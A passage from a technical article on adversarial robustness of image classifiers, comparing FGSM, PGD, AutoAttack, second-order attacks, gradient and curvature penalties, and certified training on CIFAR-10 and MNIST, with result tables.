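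| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.99% | 8.65% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 85.21% | 85.99% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM (single step, more random noise) | 78.91% | 53.52% | 48.76% | 43.96% |
| SORA (single step, adaptive length) | 79.68% | 54.02% | 48.96% | 43.97% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.17% | 54.62% | 50.99% | 46.46% |

The FGSM-trained network does slightly better on attacked images than on clean ones, yet it has no robustness at all.

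The cause is the fixed length of the step. Let s be the distance travelled in the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255, and suppose that the margin along that line is

m(s) = −1 + s(8 − s)/8

The margin is −1 at both the clean image and s = 8, where FGSM lands, so the model classifies both correctly. At s = 4 the margin is +1 and the model is wrong. The gradient at the clean image points in the right direction, but FGSM's full step of 8 overshoots the region where the model is wrong. PGD with steps of 2 finds an adversarial example after one step, where the margin is 0.5.

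Real networks show the same pattern. Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths, and its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to lower the loss only at the points the training attack reached. They report that a few updates before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean image and the training example, and the region between the two then becomes misclassified. After that, FGSM often produces images with a lower loss than the originals, and training on these images distorts the loss further.

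So strong curvature can make a gradient-based attack fail. But the attack that fails here takes only one long step, and PGD finds the adversarial examples it misses.

A short PGD run can also overestimate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 73% to 80%.

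Pan also explains that training doesn't undo the damage because the training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the model lost 69–77% of its robustness to ten-step PGD. Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of the four runs with it did, though Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

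*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which the network overfits to the training perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger. The two explanations may be compatible, since one concerns what the network learns and the other concerns why it stays that way.

### Using curvature to set the step length

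SORA prevents the collapse by estimating how far away the top of the hill is. Single-step training already calculates the gradient at two points: g where the step starts, and g′ where it ends. Let p be the sign of g, the direction of the step. The ratio of the slope at the end to the slope at the start is then

v = ⟨p, g′⟩ / ‖g‖₁

If the loss is quadratic, its slope along the step changes at a constant rate, and the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero. After a step of length α, that point is at distance

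α\* = α / (1 − v)

from the start. In the example above, the slope goes from +1 to −1 over a distance of 8, so v is −1 and α\* is 4, exactly the top of the hill. This is second-order information, since it depends on how the slope changes, but it costs no extra passes through the network.

The actual method approximates the formula by replacing α with a constant, 0.02, averaging v over many batches, and using the result for the next batch. It also caps α\* at twice the budget and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α\*. With a budget of 8/255, the cap applies unless v falls below about 0.68.

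On CIFAR-10 the curvature estimate contributed little, because the step length stayed at its cap for all but a few early batches. The random variation between pixels probably prevented the collapse. N-FGSM, which relies on random noise alone, did equally well there.

The estimate matters much more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset where single-step training collapses more easily. SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM kept only 1.90%. When Teymourian and colleagues removed SORA's curvature-based step length, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random variation barely changed it. They had fixed every method's settings in advance, which hurt N-FGSM. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9 points.

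### How much robustness survives a stronger attack

FGSM is a weak attack, and training on PGD has held up well. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, networks of four designs trained on ten-step PGD kept about 91% of their measured robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD, and so did networks trained with TRADES. The public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has lost only about three points of robust accuracy since 2017, despite years of attempts to break it. If these networks resisted PGD only because their gradients were masked, FAB and Square Attack should have revealed this in many of them, but they haven't. On Pan's networks that hadn't collapsed, those two attacks together lowered accuracy by at most another 0.02 points after Auto-PGD.

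PGD is less dependable for measuring robustness, because it overstates some models' robustness more than others'. On CIFAR-10, a single-step method, LIET, beats Pan's method by 55.97% to 54.63% under 50 steps of PGD, but loses by 49.99% to 50.45% under AutoAttack. The error can be far larger when training interferes with the gradients. NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. On a larger network, Teymourian and colleagues measured its accuracy at 29.37% under ten-step PGD and 7.13% under AutoAttack, which means PGD missed at least 28% of the vulnerable images.

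### Attacks that look for curvature

If adversarial training leaves the loss nearly flat around an image, PGD has little slope to follow, but the curvature may still show which way to go. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, built an attack on this idea. When the gradient is zero, a small perturbation r changes the loss by about

½ rᵀHr

where H is the Hessian. For a perturbation of fixed length, the best direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Calculating H is too expensive, so the attack estimates this direction with ordinary gradients:

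1. Draw a random direction d and move a short distance ξ along it.
2. Calculate the gradient there. Since the gradient at the image is zero, the result is about ξHd. Multiplying by H stretches d most along the most strongly curved directions, so the result leans towards them.
3. Repeat with other random directions and average the gradients, to reduce the noise.
4. Take a step along the average, project back into the budget and start again.

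In the earlier smooth trap, with margin −1 + 0.1a + 2b², the gradient at the centre is (0.1, 0) and points away from the adversarial examples. At the nearby point (0.06, 0.08), the gradient is (0.1, 0.32) and points mostly towards one of them.

But the averaging undermines the second-order argument. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the Hd terms cancel over many draws. In the smooth trap, the average gradient is (0.1, 0) again. This average is the slope of a blurred version of the loss, and calculating it requires only first derivatives. The attack is therefore first-order in the usual sense, despite its name.

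Blurring can still help a lot with gradient jumps. In the earlier example with a jump at b = 0.8, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 crosses the jump in about 5.5% of draws. The average slope along b is then 0.55, larger than the slope of 0.1 that misled PGD. The noisy points can fall outside the ball, so this attack, like a boundary attack, can get information from there.

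Li and colleagues tested it on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and an ℓ2 budget of 4.0. These are the accuracies of networks trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples:

| Training | ℓ2 PGD | ℓ2 second-order | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ∞ second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES | 91.7% | 3.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Ensemble | 65.3% | 65.8% | 90.2% | 88.9% |

In ℓ∞, the norm used for training, the new attack gained only about one percentage point. In ℓ2, with a budget of 4.0, it removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the PGD and TRADES networks. That budget is large for MNIST, but accuracy fell to 41% even at 2.0.

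Ensemble training uses adversarial examples made on other networks, so a network can't defend against them by masking its own gradients. The ensemble-trained network looked the weakest by a wide margin under ℓ2 PGD but was by far the strongest under the other attack. This suggests that training on its own PGD examples led the PGD-trained network to mask its gradients in ℓ2, even though it wasn't trained against ℓ2 attacks.

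Other first-order attacks have since exposed the same ℓ2 weakness in the public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, as the Boundary Attack had earlier. Finding this weakness therefore doesn't require a second-order attack, though plain PGD isn't enough. Li and colleagues saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, use the Hessian more directly. They approximate the loss near the current image with a quadratic function and step along H⁻¹g, the direction used in Newton's method. To avoid inverting H, they approximate this direction with a weighted sum of g, Hg, H²g and so on. Each product requires only one more gradient, because they estimate it from gradients at two nearby points, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did to measure curvature. But Qian and colleagues recommend separating the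 two points by at most 0.00001 times the vector that H multiplies. Few ReLU units switch over such a short distance, so this attack shouldn't be able to detect a gradient jump farther out. Newton's method can also lead to a minimum or saddle point instead of a peak, because the slope is zero at all three.

Their attack nevertheless did better than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

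| Network and training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 43.66% | 42.62% | 39.14% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 45.70% | 43.70% | 41.21% |

AutoAttack fell 1.1 to 3.5 points short of the second-order attack. If this result is right, AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples on ordinary adversarially trained networks than other evidence suggests, since Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and beat it by less than one point on each of their models.

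These numbers may be unreliable. For one defence, Qian and colleagues report the same clean accuracy (87.95%) and the same PGD accuracy (56.06%) on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error. Their PGD-trained MNIST networks also mislabel about 14% of clean digits, while the network of Mądry and colleagues mislabels 1.2%. Running the attack on the public RobustBench models would be a better test.

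### Penalising steep or changing gradients

One can train the model to have a loss on which simple attacks work, instead of training it on a better attack. Finlay and Oberman's guarantee, derived with the modulus of continuity, requires a small gradient and a small error in the linear approximation, and there are defences aimed at each.

Finlay and Oberman penalise the gradient. They start from adversarial training but let the attacker use a perturbation v of any size, at a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ). If no second derivative exceeds C, the worst case is then at most

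ℓ(x) + (λ/2) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

and training can minimise this bound without running an attack. The bound holds only if δC is below 1, and λ grows without limit as δC approaches 1. A gradient penalty is therefore a safe substitute for adversarial training only where curvature is limited.

In practice they estimate the size of the gradient by taking a step of length 0.01 and dividing the change in the loss by 0.01. This also penalises some of the error in the linear approximation, but only over that short distance, so it does not penalise a steep rise in the loss farther away.

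Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the change in the gradient:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The direction z is the one FGSM would take. FGSM training lowers the loss at the far end of such a step, which still allows a hill in the loss between the two ends. This penalty compares the slopes at the two ends, so it would be large in the hill example, where the slope goes from +1 to −1. That may be why an FGSM direction is useful here even though training on FGSM examples often fails.

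Both defences gave real but smaller gains than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, ResNeXt | 91.0% | 41.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Curvature penalty, ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 36.3% | 79.4% | 43.7% |

*The ResNeXt figures score each of 1,000 images by the best of four attacks, including the Boundary Attack and LogBarrier. The ResNet-18 figures are for 20-step PGD.*

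Training with the gradient penalty took 5 hours, compared with 12 for adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman call their method competitive. When tested at 8/255, it came within 5 points of a network trained adversarially at 2/255, but was 13 points behind one trained adversarially at 8/255.

Penalising second-order terms doesn't by itself prevent gradient masking. SOAR adds a penalty based on a quadratic approximation of the worst-case loss. Qian and colleagues found that a WideResNet trained with SOAR on CIFAR-10 kept 57.92% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 20.41% under AutoAttack.

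### Certified training

None of these defences guarantees robustness to untried attacks. Certified training aims for such a guarantee by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives only a lower bound. The usual method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values the budget allows for each pixel and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest, no perturbation within the budget can cause a misclassification.

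The ranges are loose because interval arithmetic doesn't track relations between units. If two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. A network has to be fairly simple to keep such errors from dominating the result, and that makes it less accurate.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine the two kinds of training. They first train a "teacher" network on PGD examples. A "student" of the same design then learns to give the teacher's answers on attacked images while also keeping its interval bounds tight. After training, a complete verifier checks each image. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

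| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (PGD) | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student (PGD and intervals) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teacher is probably more robust than an ordinary network, but this is unproven because the verifier couldn't confirm robustness on any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The teacher's true robust accuracy could in principle be anything up to 41.99%, while the student's is certainly between 35.84% and 36.69%. Making the student verifiable lowered its accuracy by 20 points on clean images and 5 points under AutoAttack.

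The student networks also show how much a modern set of attacks can miss. An image on which AutoAttack fails and the verifier reaches no proof may or may not be vulnerable, so the last column gives upper limits:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified | Vulnerable images that AutoAttack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | at most 3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | at most 14% |
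| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | at most 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | at most 5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | at most 25% |

On the CIFAR-10 network at the usual budget, AutoAttack found at least 95% of the adversarial examples that existed. This is good evidence for testing mainly with first-order attacks, but it comes from networks trained to be simple, so it may not carry over to the teacher.

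The best certified accuracy is still far below the best empirical accuracy. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, which means its outputs can't change by more than its input does. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes Lipschitz-based methods as clearly the best at this perturbation size. The top RobustBench model keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, 33 points more, and according to *VanillaBench* the average over 98 models is 53.44%. Some of the difference reflects network size, since certified training usually uses small networks. The rest is an unknown mix of robustness that verifiers can't yet prove and adversarial examples that attacks can't yet find.

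### Average scores and chosen inputs

How much a missed adversarial example matters depends on what the evaluation is for. In the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified about 7,917 of 10,000 clean test images correctly. It still classified 5,099 of them correctly under ten-step PGD and 4,646 under AutoAttack, so PGD missed at least 453 vulnerable images. For a researcher who wants an average score, that is an error of 4.5 percentage points. It may not affect a comparison with another model if PGD overestimates the robustness of both equally.

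An attacker who can pick any image doesn't need those 453, because PGD already works on 2,818 others. The 453 matter when someone treats a failed PGD attack as a sign of safety. For example, an operator might run PGD on every original image in advance and let the model classify only the 5,099 that PGD fails on. Nearly 9% of these are still vulnerable. If an attacker has 20 of them, picked at random, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 84%, and with 50 it is 99%.

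A much better test would delay such an attacker but not necessarily stop them. If only one surviving image in 1,000 were vulnerable, the average score would be off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker with 3,000 surviving images would still have a 95% chance of having at least one vulnerable image. With a copy of the model and a strong enough attack, they could find it privately and submit only that image.
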